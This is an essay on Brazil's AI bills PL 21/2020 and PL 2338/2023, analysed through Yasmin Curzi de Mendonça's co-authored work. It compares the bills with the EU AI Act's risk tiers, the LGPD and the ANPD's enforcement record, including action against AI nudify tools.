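# Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça on risk-based AI regulation and the EU model in Brazil

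## Curzi's work, the EU's risk-based model and Brazil's AI bills

Yasmin Curzi de Mendonça is a Brazilian law professor and researcher who has written since 2020 on how Brazil should regulate artificial intelligence and what it can learn from Europe. Brazil has no general AI law yet, but its Congress has worked on two very different bills. The first, PL 21/2020 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, a bill), was a short statement of principles. The second, PL 2338/2023, follows the European Union's risk-based approach, in which legal duties increase with the harm that a use of AI could cause. Curzi's main publications on AI regulation date from the years of the first bill, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal. The Senate has since replaced the Brazilian text they criticise, and the European text they describe has also changed, so anyone who applies them to today's debate has to account for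 those changes.

### Curzi's career and writings

Curzi took first degrees in law and social science at FGV, a private university in Rio de Janeiro, then a master's at PUC-Rio and a doctorate at IESP-UERJ, the social science institute of Rio's state university, according to FGV Law School's *Yasmin Curzi*, an undated staff profile. From 2019 to 2024 she was a researcher at the law school's Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV), working on human rights and technology, platform regulation, gender and digital democracy. She coordinated an EU-supported project on media and democracy, and a coalition on platform responsibility at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. AI regulation seems to be a secondary topic for her, since most of her work is about online platforms and the people they harm.

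In 2024 she moved to a fellowship at the University of Virginia. Her page there, DTD Lab's *Yasmin Curzi*, lists her as a postdoctoral research fellow for 2024–26 and includes ten online events in the Gender & Tech series, the last in May 2026. News items on the same page list her as a research affiliate, while her FGV profile still lists her as a professor in Rio. It is unclear which post she holds at the end of 2026.

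Curzi's views on AI regulation come mainly from three co-written texts. The earliest is a 2020 CTS-FGV policy paper, with Hartmann as first author and Curzi among several co-authors. In it, the center responded to a public consultation that the science ministry held between December 2019 and March 2020 on a draft of the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA). The center asked for an independent regulator "capable of reviewing and licensing algorithmic decision systems". The regulator would decide what audits to require and what technical and legal conditions a system must meet. It would also decide where to allow automated decisions at all, based on the risk each category of system poses to people's rights and how opaque the system is.

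Curzi and two colleagues later remarked that this resembled the EU's draft law. The order of events is worth noticing, because the European Commission published that draft only in April 2021, a year after the Brazilian consultation closed. The Rio group was not simply copying a European bill. (It may still have had European ideas in view: the Commission had floated a risk-based approach in a white paper in February 2020.)

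The ministry adopted the EBIA in April 2021, and in May Curzi and Walter B. Gaspar published a report on it titled *Artificial Intelligence in Brazil Still Lacks a Strategy*. The final EBIA had 73 "strategic actions" but no clear measures of success, precise timeline or budget, and it didn't name anyone responsible for most of the actions.

*AI Regulation in Brazil* (Belli, Gaspar and Curzi, 2022), the third text, is the fullest statement. It was drafted while PL 21/2020 was before the Senate, published in *Computer Law & Security Review* in 2023, and covers both the EBIA and the bill. Its argument rests on the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a new technology's effects to write good rules, but by the time they know enough, the technology is so embedded that they can hardly change its course. Belli and colleagues accuse Brazil of an "anti-Collingridge" approach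 that combines both problems: the government moved early, made little use of the information its own consultation had gathered, and ended up with a bill too weak to have much influence on AI.

The second half of the article's subtitle, "need to learn from the data protection experience", refers to the LGPD, Brazil's general data protection law of 2018. The LGPD draws heavily on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), so it is the obvious precedent for how a European-style AI law would fare in Brazil. It sets the conditions under which companies and public bodies may handle personal data and gives people the right to request a review of fully automated decisions about them. A national data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces it.

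### The EU AI Act's four levels

In the 2022 draft, Belli and colleagues compared three foreign approaches to AI regulation. The EU was attempting to cover all AI systems with one law, the US tended to issue guidance for each sector and leave companies to implement it, and China had rules for one kind of system, recommendation algorithms. They did not say which approach was best, but concluded that all three had moved beyond stating principles, while Brazil's bill had not.

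The EU AI Act mostly classifies uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. The same language model can bring heavy legal duties in one office and none in another, depending on how people use it. The adopted law kept the four levels of risk in the Commission's proposal (unacceptable, high, limited and minimal). A single company's personnel department could use AI in ways that fall under all four.

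Systems that pose an unacceptable risk are banned. For example, an employer may not use a system that infers workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

Most of the Act's text deals with high risk. Software that ranks job applicants falls here, as do many systems for credit scoring, school admissions and border control. The provider, meaning the company that develops the software and puts it on the market, must:

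- manage the system's risks over its whole life, and check the training data for errors and bias;
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs;
- design it so that a person can oversee it, and make it adequately accurate and secure;
- put it through a conformity assessment (a formal check against all these requirements) before sale, and register it in an EU database.

The employer who buys the software must also keep its logs, tell applicants that it is being used and assign a competent person to supervise it. Public bodies, and some private ones, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using such a system. Belli and colleagues describe the European approach as resting partly on authorisation before a product reaches the market. That is a little strong, because for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself,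 without an outside body's approval.

Limited-risk systems carry a duty of disclosure. If the department has a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, applicants must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine. The spam filter on the department's inbox is minimal risk, and the Act adds no specific duties for it.

After the Commission proposed the Act, lawmakers added a large part that falls outside these risk tiers. It covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Developers must document these models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. These duties depart from the Act's principle of regulating AI according to its use, because they apply to models regardless of how they are used.

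The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a postponement, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. On that timetable, there will be no record before 2028 of how the high-risk duties, the part of the Act that Brazil's present bill most resembles, work in Europe.

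### From PL 21/2020 to PL 2338/2023

Eduardo Bismarck, a federal deputy, introduced PL 21/2020 in February 2020, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, passed it in September 2021. The bill listed aims and principles for AI, limited state intervention to cases where it was necessary, and left the detail to existing sector regulators. Belli and colleagues objected, among other things, that it contradicted consumer law and the LGPD. When they wrote, the bill was on a fast track through the Senate.

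In February 2022 the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, set up a commission of eighteen jurists, led by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, to write a replacement for PL 21/2020 and two smaller bills. The commission delivered a report and a draft law that December, and Pacheco introduced the draft in May 2023 as PL 2338/2023. After a year and a half in a temporary committee, the Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024.

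The new bill has little in common with the old one. It bans uses that pose an "excessive risk" and sets stricter duties for a list of "high-risk" uses. These duties include an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect people's rights and what has been done to reduce the harm. People affected by a high-risk system could demand an explanation, contest the result and ask for human review. The ANPD would coordinate the various regulators. The bill clearly shows European influence, but it has two levels of risk rather than the EU's four and gives individual rights a more prominent place.

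The Chamber set up a special committee on the bill in May 2025. Luísa Canziani, who had earlier steered PL 21/2020 through the Chamber, chairs the committee. The rapporteur, who writes the version of the bill that members vote on, is Aguinaldo Ribeiro of the centre-right party PP.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Chamber has still not voted. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and wanted talks with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Ribeiro's report was not ready either, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. A deal in advance would help because any Chamber amendments would send the bill back to the Senate, which can accept or reject them. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections, according to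 Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026), and companies faced the electoral court's strict rules on AI in the campaign without a general AI law.

Bitencourt (2026), in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, attributed some of the delay to a quarrel between President Lula and Davi Alcolumbre, the president of the Senate, after the Senate rejected Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court. Motta saw no point in hurrying a bill that would return to a Senate at odds with the government. Lula and Alcolumbre reconciled shortly before the elections, and one unnamed person close to the government expected the bill to move again. On 1 October the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

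That prediction has not come true so far. Verenicz (2026), in *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*, reported in November that the government's priorities for the rest of the year were betting, a debt-relief programme and the regulation of big technology companies, and that it wanted votes before a more right-wing Congress takes over. At the start of December, the Chamber passed a different technology bill, on competition in digital markets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*).

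It is hard to tell what Ribeiro will propose. At a conference in Brasília on 11 November, he argued that ordinary legislation cannot keep up with the technology, so the rules need flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates. Borges (2026), in *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, reported that he also said there are no established models to guide Brazil. That claim is odd from the rapporteur of a bill with so visible a European model, though the postponement in Brussels lends it some support if he meant models with a track record.

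In an interview published on 27 November, the director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil accused Ribeiro of hollowing out AI regulation while also securing tax breaks for data centres (Prado, 2026, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*). Ribeiro was the rapporteur for the tax scheme, which the government expected to cost R$7.2 billion between 2026 and 2028. But the flexible rules he favours could be weak or strong, depending on who may update them and in which direction, and only the text of his report can show which.

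The bill will remain pending if the Chamber has not finished with it when the current term ends on 31 January 2027. The Chamber's rules shelve most unfinished bills at the end of a term, but exempt those that come from the Senate. The special committee, however, ends with the term, so a new Chamber might have to start again with a new committee and perhaps a new rapporteur.

Brazil therefore still has time to choose what to take from the European model. In 2022 Belli and colleagues, writing about a bill that borrowed too little, said that the country had a lot of ground to cover but could learn from experience abroad and avoid its shortcomings. Now that the Senate has passed a bill that borrows a good deal, their work raises the harder question of which parts of the model suit Brazil and what must exist there before those parts can work.

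## Risk classification, impact assessments and fundamental rights

Belli and colleagues thought PL 21/2020 regulated risk far too little. The bill had ten articles, while the EU proposal they compared it with had 85 articles, 89 recitals and several annexes. They called the wish for light regulation "understandable" and gave the bill credit for some transparency provisions. But they found only vague detail, or almost none, on how anyone would assess an AI system's risk and who would oversee the result, which a risk-based law needs to specify.

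### The same duties for every system

The bill's first article set out principles for developing and using AI in Brazil without distinguishing between the people and companies it applied to. Belli and colleagues, drawing on a technical note by the research centre LAPIN, warned that small firms could end up with excessive duties, and that sophisticated systems in health, transport or the military could escape the closer risk assessment they need. The second risk seems more real than the first. A law that consists mostly of principles gives small firms little to comply with, but under this bill, software that helps a doctor choose a treatment would have faced no more checks than a spam filter.

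PL 5051/2019, a bill by Senator Styvenson Valentim that the Senate was considering together with PL 21/2020, erred the other way. It made every automated decision subject to a human one. Belli and colleagues objected that this ignored how much risk varies between uses and would burden those for which a lighter rule was enough. But the bill scaled supervision to the risk, so the burden for a trivial system might have been small. It also made the human supervisor liable for any damage the system caused, which would have given employees a good reason to refuse the job.

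The 2020 CTS-FGV policy paper proposed much stronger regulation than either bill. An independent regulator would license algorithmic decision systems according to their opacity and their risk to people's rights, and would decide which decisions need a fuller explanation or a human review. Opacity is a sensible second test. A points table and a neural network can both score loan applicants, with the same stakes for the applicants, but an auditor can find a mistake much more easily in the points table.

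Licensing makes a system wait for the regulator's review, so a slow regulator delays everyone. Neither the EU nor the Brazilian Senate chose licensing. Belli and colleagues quoted the proposal with approval in 2022, but their conclusions asked for named responsible bodies with enough resources and did not repeat the call for licences.

### Two conflicts with the LGPD

Belli and colleagues also argued that PL 21/2020 would have weakened rights that Brazilians already had under the LGPD. They set the two texts against each other on discrimination and on transparency (the quotations are in their translation):

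| | LGPD | PL 21/2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "impossibility of processing personal data for illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes" | "mitigate the possibility of using systems for illicit or abusive discriminatory purposes" |
| Transparency | On request, clear information about the criteria behind any fully automated decision that affects the person's interests | Information about a system's general criteria only where there is "a potential of considerable risk to fundamental rights" |

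On discrimination, they read the bill as replacing a ban with a duty to reduce the problem. They thought this ignored the evidence that some technologies, such as facial recognition, are especially prone to bias. The bill's clause is about purposes, and a law can ban the deliberate use of software to discriminate instead of only mitigating it. "Mitigate" would suit a rule about effects, because nobody can guarantee that a statistical system treats all groups equally. Read literally, neither the bill nor the LGPD would cover a CV filter that has learned from past hiring to mark women down, if nobody intended it to discriminate.

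The transparency conflict concerns article 20 of the LGPD, which also lets people request a review of fully automated decisions. Belli and colleagues pointed out that it can be more forceful than the GDPR rule it resembles, because it covers decisions that affect any interest of the person, however minor. The remedy is weaker, though. The GDPR entitles people to human intervention, while the LGPD does not specify who or what must carry out the review. (The 2018 text promised review by a natural person, but an amendment in 2019 removed those words.)

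It is less certain than the article suggests that PL 21/2020 would have cut this right back. The bill did not repeal article 20, and a court could have applied both laws, with the stronger right surviving wherever a system processed personal data. A company could equally have argued that the later and more specific law governed AI. Someone who wanted an explanation might have had to go to court to find out which reading was correct. (Readers who look up the clause should know that the preprint once cites it as part of article 6. It belongs to the list of principles in article 5.)

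### Liability and the impossible proof

Under PL 21/2020, developers and operators of AI would have been liable only for intent or fault, unless another law provided otherwise. According to Belli and colleagues, a victim would first have to discover that an AI system was involved and that it had treated her unlawfully. She would then have to prove where the failure occurred, which company in the chain was responsible and to what degree, and how that company's conduct caused her loss. Most people lack the training and access to do this. They called this burden a *probatio diabolica*, the Roman lawyers' term for a legally required proof that is impossible to provide.

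They accepted that fault, rather than strict liability, was the right standard in some cases. They proposed different liability regimes that would take account of the use, its risk, the system's autonomy, each party's role and the user's vulnerability.

The Chamber had moved some way towards this. After criticism at its public hearings, it added two exceptions to the fault rule. Strict liability would apply in consumer relations, in line with Brazil's consumer code. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, would be liable for damage their agents caused to third parties, and could then recover the money from an agent who was at fault. These exceptions cover many organisations, including banks, online shops and public hospitals. Belli and colleagues report them, but a few pages later return to the problem of impossible proof as if the fault rule still applied generally.

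The exceptions left some people out. If a private company's software had unfairly rejected a job applicant, she would probably still have had to prove fault, because she is not the employer's customer. Even under strict liability, a victim must show that the system caused the harm.

### A hiring system under PL 2338/2023

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and passes the top twenty to a manager. PL 21/2020 would have given the chain a few principles to respect. The present bill would require it to follow several steps. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) describes these steps, based on the text that a Senate committee approved five days before the full vote. Zanatta and Rielli both belong to Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation that contributed to the draft and campaigned for it. Eduardo Gomes,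 the rapporteur of the committee's text, had proposed a six-article bill of AI principles in 2020.

The first step is an optional preliminary assessment, in which the developer or others in the chain work out the system's level of risk before anyone sells or uses it. The clause as it reached the Chamber, which Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* reproduces, treats the assessment as good practice and offers firms benefits for doing it, such as possible priority in conformity assessments. Sector regulators may simplify or waive the preliminary assessment.

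The bill classifies recruitment, screening and the evaluation of candidates as high-risk uses, so the chain's software is high-risk whether or not anyone has done a preliminary assessment. If the software also judged applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would still be high-risk in Brazil. The EU bans emotion recognition in the workplace, and the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to recruitment. The coalition of more than 50 organisations wants Brazil to ban emotion recognition in public and semi-open places, except for supervised clinical use.

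A high-risk system needs an algorithmic impact assessment before it goes into circulation. Developers and companies that deploy AI may use their own method, but they must at least weigh the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, set out measures to reduce the harm and judge how well they work. Each company's duties depend on its role. The software developer and the supermarket may request information from each other, subject to trade secrets, because the developer knows how the ranking works and the supermarket knows who applies and what happens to them. It is not clear how much of the work a chain that only buys a finished product would have to do. The companies must publish their conclusions, again subject to trade secrets, and later regulations will set out when they have to share the assessment with a regulator.

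An earlier version would have let workers take part in these assessments. Gomes removed that provision and another on mass layoffs in November 2024 at the request of the National Confederation of Industry.

Under the bill, everyone affected by an AI system, whatever its risk, has the right to know they are dealing with one, to have their data protected and to have unlawful bias corrected. Because hiring software is high-risk, a rejected job applicant could also demand an explanation, contest the result and ask a human to review it. Trade secrets limit the explanation, and the bill makes all three of these additional rights depend on "the state of the art in technological development". That second limit could become a loophole if companies can claim that nobody knows how to explain their model.

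The LGPD's right to review applies only to fully automated decisions, so the chain in this example could reply that a manager made the choice, even if the manager never saw the eighty CVs the software had put at the bottom. That reply would not work under the bill, because its high-risk rights also cover recommendations.

The EU's counterpart to the Brazilian assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment in article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to fewer organisations. The only users of high-risk systems that must carry it out are public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city government that used the CV software would need an assessment, but the supermarket would not. The developer would still have its own duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

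The European rules also specify the assessment's content more precisely. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often, which groups the system may affect and what harm they could suffer. It must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must then notify the supervisory authority of the results. Brazil would require assessments from more private companies and ask them to publish more, but it would leave much of the content to the companies and to future regulation.

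### Which criticisms the new bill answers

The Senate text answers the objection about uniform duties by applying the heavier obligations only to high-risk uses. It also avoids the error of PL 5051/2019 by requiring human review only for those uses. On discrimination, it goes further than Belli and colleagues asked. It defines indirect discrimination as a seemingly neutral rule or practice that puts a group at an unlawful or abusive disadvantage, which would cover the CV filter that marks women down even if no one intended it to.

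The bill's liability rules have changed twice. The draft that Rodrigo Pacheco introduced in 2023 made developers and operators strictly liable for harm from high-risk systems and presumed them at fault for harm from other systems. The Senate replaced this with what Dannemann's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024), a law firm's note, calls "different civil liability regimes". Consumer cases stay under the consumer code, and other cases fall under the civil code and special laws. Courts must consider the system's autonomy and degree of risk when they choose a regime, and both criteria were on Belli and colleagues' list. Judges must also reverse the burden of proof when the way a system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove the case. This could help the rejected applicant more than strict liability, because the company would have to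 explain what its software did.

The Senate text only partly addresses transparency. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) gave anyone affected by an AI system the right to an explanation, normally within fifteen days. The Senate text confines that right to high-risk systems, so explanations again depend on the level of risk, much as they did in PL 21/2020. It expressly preserves people's rights under the LGPD, which removes most of the legal conflict, but problems can still arise, as with credit scoring. Pacheco's draft listed credit scoring as high-risk, and the Senate removed it from the list. Unless a regulator or court returns it to the high-risk category by treating credit as an essential service, a rejected borrower would have to rely on the LGPD, which does not help if a bank clerk formally made the decision.

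The bill bans real-time biometric identification in public places, including facial recognition, which Belli and colleagues mentioned in 2022. The exceptions are large: criminal investigations with a judge's permission, finding victims and missing people, cases where people are caught committing serious crimes, and recapturing fugitives. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argues that this would legalise much of what Brazilian police already do, and that the bill does not specify which risk level or safeguards apply to the permitted uses. The coalition also objects that several other bans, including the one on systems that produce child abuse material, cover only systems built "with the purpose of" causing the harm. Intent is hard to prove, so these bans reintroduce the difficulty that the liability chapter tries to remove.

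### Can companies classify themselves?

A company that rates its own product's risk has an obvious interest in a low rating, and impact assessments raise a similar worry. According to an article in Latinoamérica21 about the technology industry in general, companies write their own impact reports, reveal little about their methods and face no independent audit. The licensing body in the 2020 proposal would have addressed this directly by judging a system before anyone could use it.

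The usual defence of self-assessment is that no regulator could examine every chatbot and spam filter in the country, so whoever knows the product has to assess it first, and the authorities can then correct the result. Pacheco's draft required developers to make a preliminary assessment of every system and keep a record of it, even when the result was not high-risk. The authority could reclassify the system and order an impact assessment, and a company that submitted a false or incomplete assessment risked a penalty. The EU Act also lets developers argue that a system in a listed area is not high-risk, but they must document their reasons before putting it on the market.

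That reply is weaker for the text the Senate passed. A penalty for a dishonest assessment does little if a company can lawfully skip the assessment, which also leaves an authority with no record to work from. The statutory list still protects people in clear cases such as hiring. Other entries on the list require a judgement, such as whether software was a "determining" factor in admitting a student or whether a medical tool poses a "significant" risk. A written assessment would be most useful in those cases. The coalition therefore wants the Chamber to make the assessment compulsory, with a simpler version or a waiver for small companies. This seems a modest request, since the bill already exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. Even a compulsory assessment would depend on a regulator able to check it.

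### Ranking algorithms

None of this is Curzi's own assessment of PL 2338/2023. Her author page at Bot Populi, an online magazine about technology and society, lists one four-minute piece dated 17 December, with no title or year. That listing is not evidence of her views on AI regulation.

A more recent article she co-wrote is about online platforms' responsibility for advertising. According to DTD Lab's summary, it argues that business models built on algorithmic ranking can damage the integrity of public debate, so platforms should accept duties of transparency, outside observation and accountability. It uses the concept of "information integrity", which roughly means that people can get reliable, accurate and diverse information.

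"Information integrity" was one of the most disputed phrases in the Senate's AI bill. Zanatta and Rielli report that the final committee text kept a definition of it but removed risks to information integrity from the criteria for adding new high-risk uses. The committee also deleted a duty on developers of generative AI to look for such risks before release. Under a new article 77, only a separate law may regulate how content circulates online where free expression could suffer, including through AI systems that moderate or recommend posts. The coalition wants large-scale recommendation systems designed to maximise engagement back on the high-risk list when they threaten free expression or other fundamental rights. It argues that regulating the AI behind a feed is different from regulating the platform, and that Brazil needs rules for this AI at least until it has a specific law for such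 systems.

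## Importing a European model and enforcing it in Brazil

With the LGPD, Brazil imported a European model and created an authority to enforce it. Belli and colleagues considered the model well structured, but wrote in 2022 that regulation was "only in its early phase". They expected the same obstacles to return with AI, and probably to be worse, because the rules would again be new, technical and hard to comply with.

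### What the LGPD needed besides a text

A clinic might use software to predict which patients will miss their appointments. The LGPD lets the clinic use only data that are "pertinent, proportionate and not excessive" for that purpose. A patient's address may improve the prediction, but it also reveals a good deal about the patient's income. The statute doesn't settle whether using the address is excessive, so the clinic needs guidance from the regulator. Belli and colleagues raised the same problem about the duty to explain automated decisions in "clear and adequate" terms, when a system may weigh more variables than anyone can easily describe. In 2022, they reported, Brazilian firms had no regulatory advice on such questions.

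Guidance is of little use to a clinic if nobody there can apply it. Brazil had very few data protection courses or specialists before 2018, and the article describes the typical professional as poorly trained. As evidence, it cites a November 2021 survey by Cetic.br, a Brazilian centre that studies the use of digital technology, which found that fewer than half of health providers complied with the LGPD. The survey result covers only one sector, three months after the law came fully into force, so it is better evidence of a slow start than of lasting failure.

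The clinic also needs some reason to think that anyone will check. The ANPD has existed only since November 2020. When the article was written, the authority had just grown from 36 people to 72, most of them on loan from other public bodies and new to the subject. Only two or three had a technical background, according to an informal estimate from ANPD staff at a conference in July 2022. That estimate is the least reliable of these figures, though it is probably not far off for so small an office. The budget was very limited, and the authority had only just gained formal autonomy after starting out under the president's office.

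Fixing one of these shortages does not fix the others. New inspectors could not have told the clinic whether to use addresses until someone had decided the question, and even an excellent guide would not help a clinic with nobody to read it.

### The ANPD since 2022

The ANPD is now stronger. In September 2025 the government turned it from an "authority" into a regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, nearly three times the total staff Belli and colleagues had counted. The agency has to fill them by public competition, and it is unclear how many it had filled by December 2026 or whether its budget has kept pace. It is still linked to the Ministry of Justice, but Brazilian regulatory agencies are usually linked to a ministry without taking orders from it.

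The ANPD has also written many of the rules it lacked. In a December 2025 presentation to the Chamber of Deputies, it listed regulations on inspections, the calculation of penalties and small firms, along with a series of guides. It also mentioned an AI sandbox, a scheme in which companies test systems under the regulator's supervision. But in a note on its plans for the next two years, the ANPD (2026) reported that it had finished only one of the 19 items on its current regulatory agenda. Another 17 were under way.

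The agency's enforcement has been uneven. Under the LGPD it can fine a company up to 2% of its Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per violation, and can order it to stop processing data. In July 2023 it issued its first fine, of R$14,400, to a small company. A year later it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and let the company resume only after Meta agreed to changes. So a small regulator can make a very large company change its practices, at least when the company has a Brazilian business to protect and the regulator picks a single clear target.

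The government has also added to the ANPD's workload by choosing it to enforce the ECA Digital, a 2025 law that protects children and adolescents online and has applied since March 2026. The law covers any digital product or service that minors are likely to use, including games, social networks, app stores and chatbots. According to Data Privacy Brasil, the agency was consulting on two guides to the law in the first half of 2026, one on checking users' ages and the other on which suppliers the law covers. Companies again had a law in force, or about to be, before they had guidance on some of its basic terms.

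PL 2338/2023 would give the ANPD a third large task. Besides coordinating the other regulators, the ANPD would supervise AI in any part of the economy that has no regulator of its own. Banks have the central bank and health insurers have a health agency, but the ANPD would probably supervise a supermarket's use of AI to rank job applicants.

### AI-generated nudes as a test of existing law

"Nudify" tools turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X were openly doing this with Grok, the site's built-in AI. On 12 January, Curzi published an opinion piece in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* whose headline translates as "Companies profit from the digital sexualisation of women and children". In February, she and three colleagues, including Gaspar, set out a legal argument in a policy brief.

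That brief, *Desindexação de Sites de “Nudify” pelo Google* (Curzi, Nunes and colleagues, 2026), tracked Brazilian searches for the word "nudify" over five years. Google Trends showed no interest until July 2023 and a peak in the week of 28 December 2025. The index measures relative interest, not the number of searches, and some people searching at the peak may only have been following the news about Grok. Related searches such as "free nudify" and "despir ia" ("undress AI") look more like attempts to find a tool. The brief's figures on victims are more informative. In 2025 the organisation SaferNet Brasil identified 173 victims of sexual deepfakes in schools in ten states. All were female, and they included pupils and teachers.

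Curzi and colleagues argue that the LGPD already applies to nudify tools. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, and a site that turns it into a fake nude will often have no valid legal basis for processing it. The ANPD could therefore impose penalties, and victims could seek damages or a court order to stop the processing. Curzi and colleagues write more cautiously that the tools fall "at least potentially" under the ECA Digital, which protects minors. That law requires suppliers to prevent and reduce the risk of sexual exploitation. It also requires platforms to remove content that violates children's rights once the victim, a representative or a prosecutor notifies them, without waiting for a judge.

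The argument about the LGPD seems right, and it means Brazil can act against these sites without an AI law. But a fine based on Brazilian revenue is little threat to an anonymous site abroad that may have no declared revenue in Brazil. Perhaps for this reason, the brief addresses its recommendations to Google rather than to the ANPD. Google does not host the sites, but it is easy to find and has a lot to lose in Brazil. The brief recommends that Google remove nudify sites and their mirror copies from search results, stop suggesting related terms and warn people who search for them.

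The authorities also started with a large company. In a January technical note, the ANPD (2026) examined possible violations of the LGPD by Grok. Nascimento (2026) reported in *Brazil recommends X block sexualized content using Grok* that on 20 January the agency, the national consumer secretariat and federal prosecutors jointly recommended that X prevent the use of Grok to make sexualized content, and gave it 30 days to set up ways to remove such content. By 12 February, according to a *Folha* headline cited in the brief, the government was demanding that X prevent the creation of sexual images with Grok.

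In July the Ministry of Justice turned to separate websites, sending the federal police and the ANPD a list of 32 sites that use AI to turn photos into nudes (Lucca, 2026, *Ministério identifica 32 sites de IA que alteram fotos para gerar nudez*). The list came from a technical note by the ministry's digital rights secretariat, which was widening its monitoring of such tools on the open web (Prensa Latina, 2026, *Brasil identifica 32 sites de IA que geram nudes falsos*). By 19 August the ministry was asking both bodies to block 80 sites (Lopes, 2026, *Ministério da Justiça pede à PF e à ANPD bloqueio*).

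During the year the ANPD (2026) also opened a monitoring case on what AI services, apps and app stores do to prevent fake intimate images, and published a 163-page study, *Deepfakes* (2026). In late November it was still working with the ministry and the police to check platforms' safeguards, now against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and reports of child sexual exploitation were rising (Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026)).

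None of these steps was a fine. This may be reasonable, since a regulator needs evidence before it can punish anyone, and a warning to X may protect more people than a penalty against an obscure site. But the agency was still collecting basic information months after Curzi and her colleagues had argued that the legal basis already existed. A new statute could still help a little. A government Grupo de Trabalho sobre deepfakes (working group on deepfakes) has recommended that PL 2338/2023 include specific protection against "deepnudes" and a preliminary assessment for generative AI. This would give the ANPD a clearer rule to apply, but it would not add staff to enforce it.

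### Is the new bill a transplant?

Lawyers use the term "transplant" for a law taken from one country and adopted in another. The LGPD is a fairly clear case, and critics of PL 2338/2023 can say the same of that bill. Mendes and Kira (2023), in *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, disagree with that description of the bill. They accept that it mirrors the EU Act in many respects, including the definition of AI, the list of high-risk uses and the ban on social scoring. But they argue that it differs by giving individuals rights and the means to enforce them, and by setting its own rules on liability. They connect this choice to Brazilian conditions, citing the finding that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil in 2019 were Black.

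Mendes was the rapporteur of the commission that drafted the bill, so she is not a neutral witness. The contrast is also a little too sharp, because Europeans already have rights over automated decisions under the GDPR. The fair comparison is between the Brazilian bill and the GDPR and AI Act together. The final AI Act also contains a right to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, and Mendes and Kira were describing the Brazilian bill's 2023 draft, before the Senate narrowed its right to an explanation. Still, a bill with two levels of risk and a chapter of rights is more than a translation of the European model, and could fairly be called an adapted import.

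The rights also matter because the EU Act takes its form from product safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against set requirements before selling it. This works well for a toaster, because an electrical fault is dangerous wherever the toaster is used. Whether an AI system discriminates depends much more on where and how people use it. Marco Almada and Anca Radu argued in 2024 that this form undermines the Act's own aim of protecting fundamental rights, and that the weakness would spread if the Act became a global standard (summarised in Crum, *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, 2025). The objection applies less to Brazil's bill than to a pure copy of the Act, because a rejected applicant could challenge the decision itself, even if the software had passed every check before sale.

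Crum is mainly interested in how rules spread. The "Brussels effect" is the EU's ability to turn its rules into global ones. It happens when other governments copy an EU law, as Brazil did with data protection, or when companies apply EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product costs more. Crum doubts that the AI Act will repeat the GDPR's success. AI's risks are more uncertain than those of data protection, a few giant firms may not dominate the market, and much of the Act sets out procedures whose content is still undecided. Crum expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which countries and the EU try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively.

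Belli and colleagues, writing before most of this debate, noted that the Commission openly wanted the AI Act to shape global norms, as the GDPR had. Their advice to learn from experience abroad is close to Crum's view. They do not raise the objection about product safety. They would agree with Mendes and Kira that a Brazilian law must suit Brazil, but they judged suitability mainly by whether the law fitted with the LGPD and had named, funded bodies responsible for it. Mendes and Kira hardly discuss such bodies in their essay.

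Mutual learning also needs results to learn from, and the EU's postponed high-risk duties will not supply any for some time.

### Does weak enforcement count against the European model?

The ANPD's early history could be an argument for a simpler law. The EU model depends on technical standards, testing bodies and supervisors in 27 countries, and even in the EU it is behind schedule. If Brazil passes a demanding law and does not enforce it, companies that ignore it will save the money that careful ones spend on compliance. Small firms, which can least afford lawyers to interpret vague duties, may suffer most.

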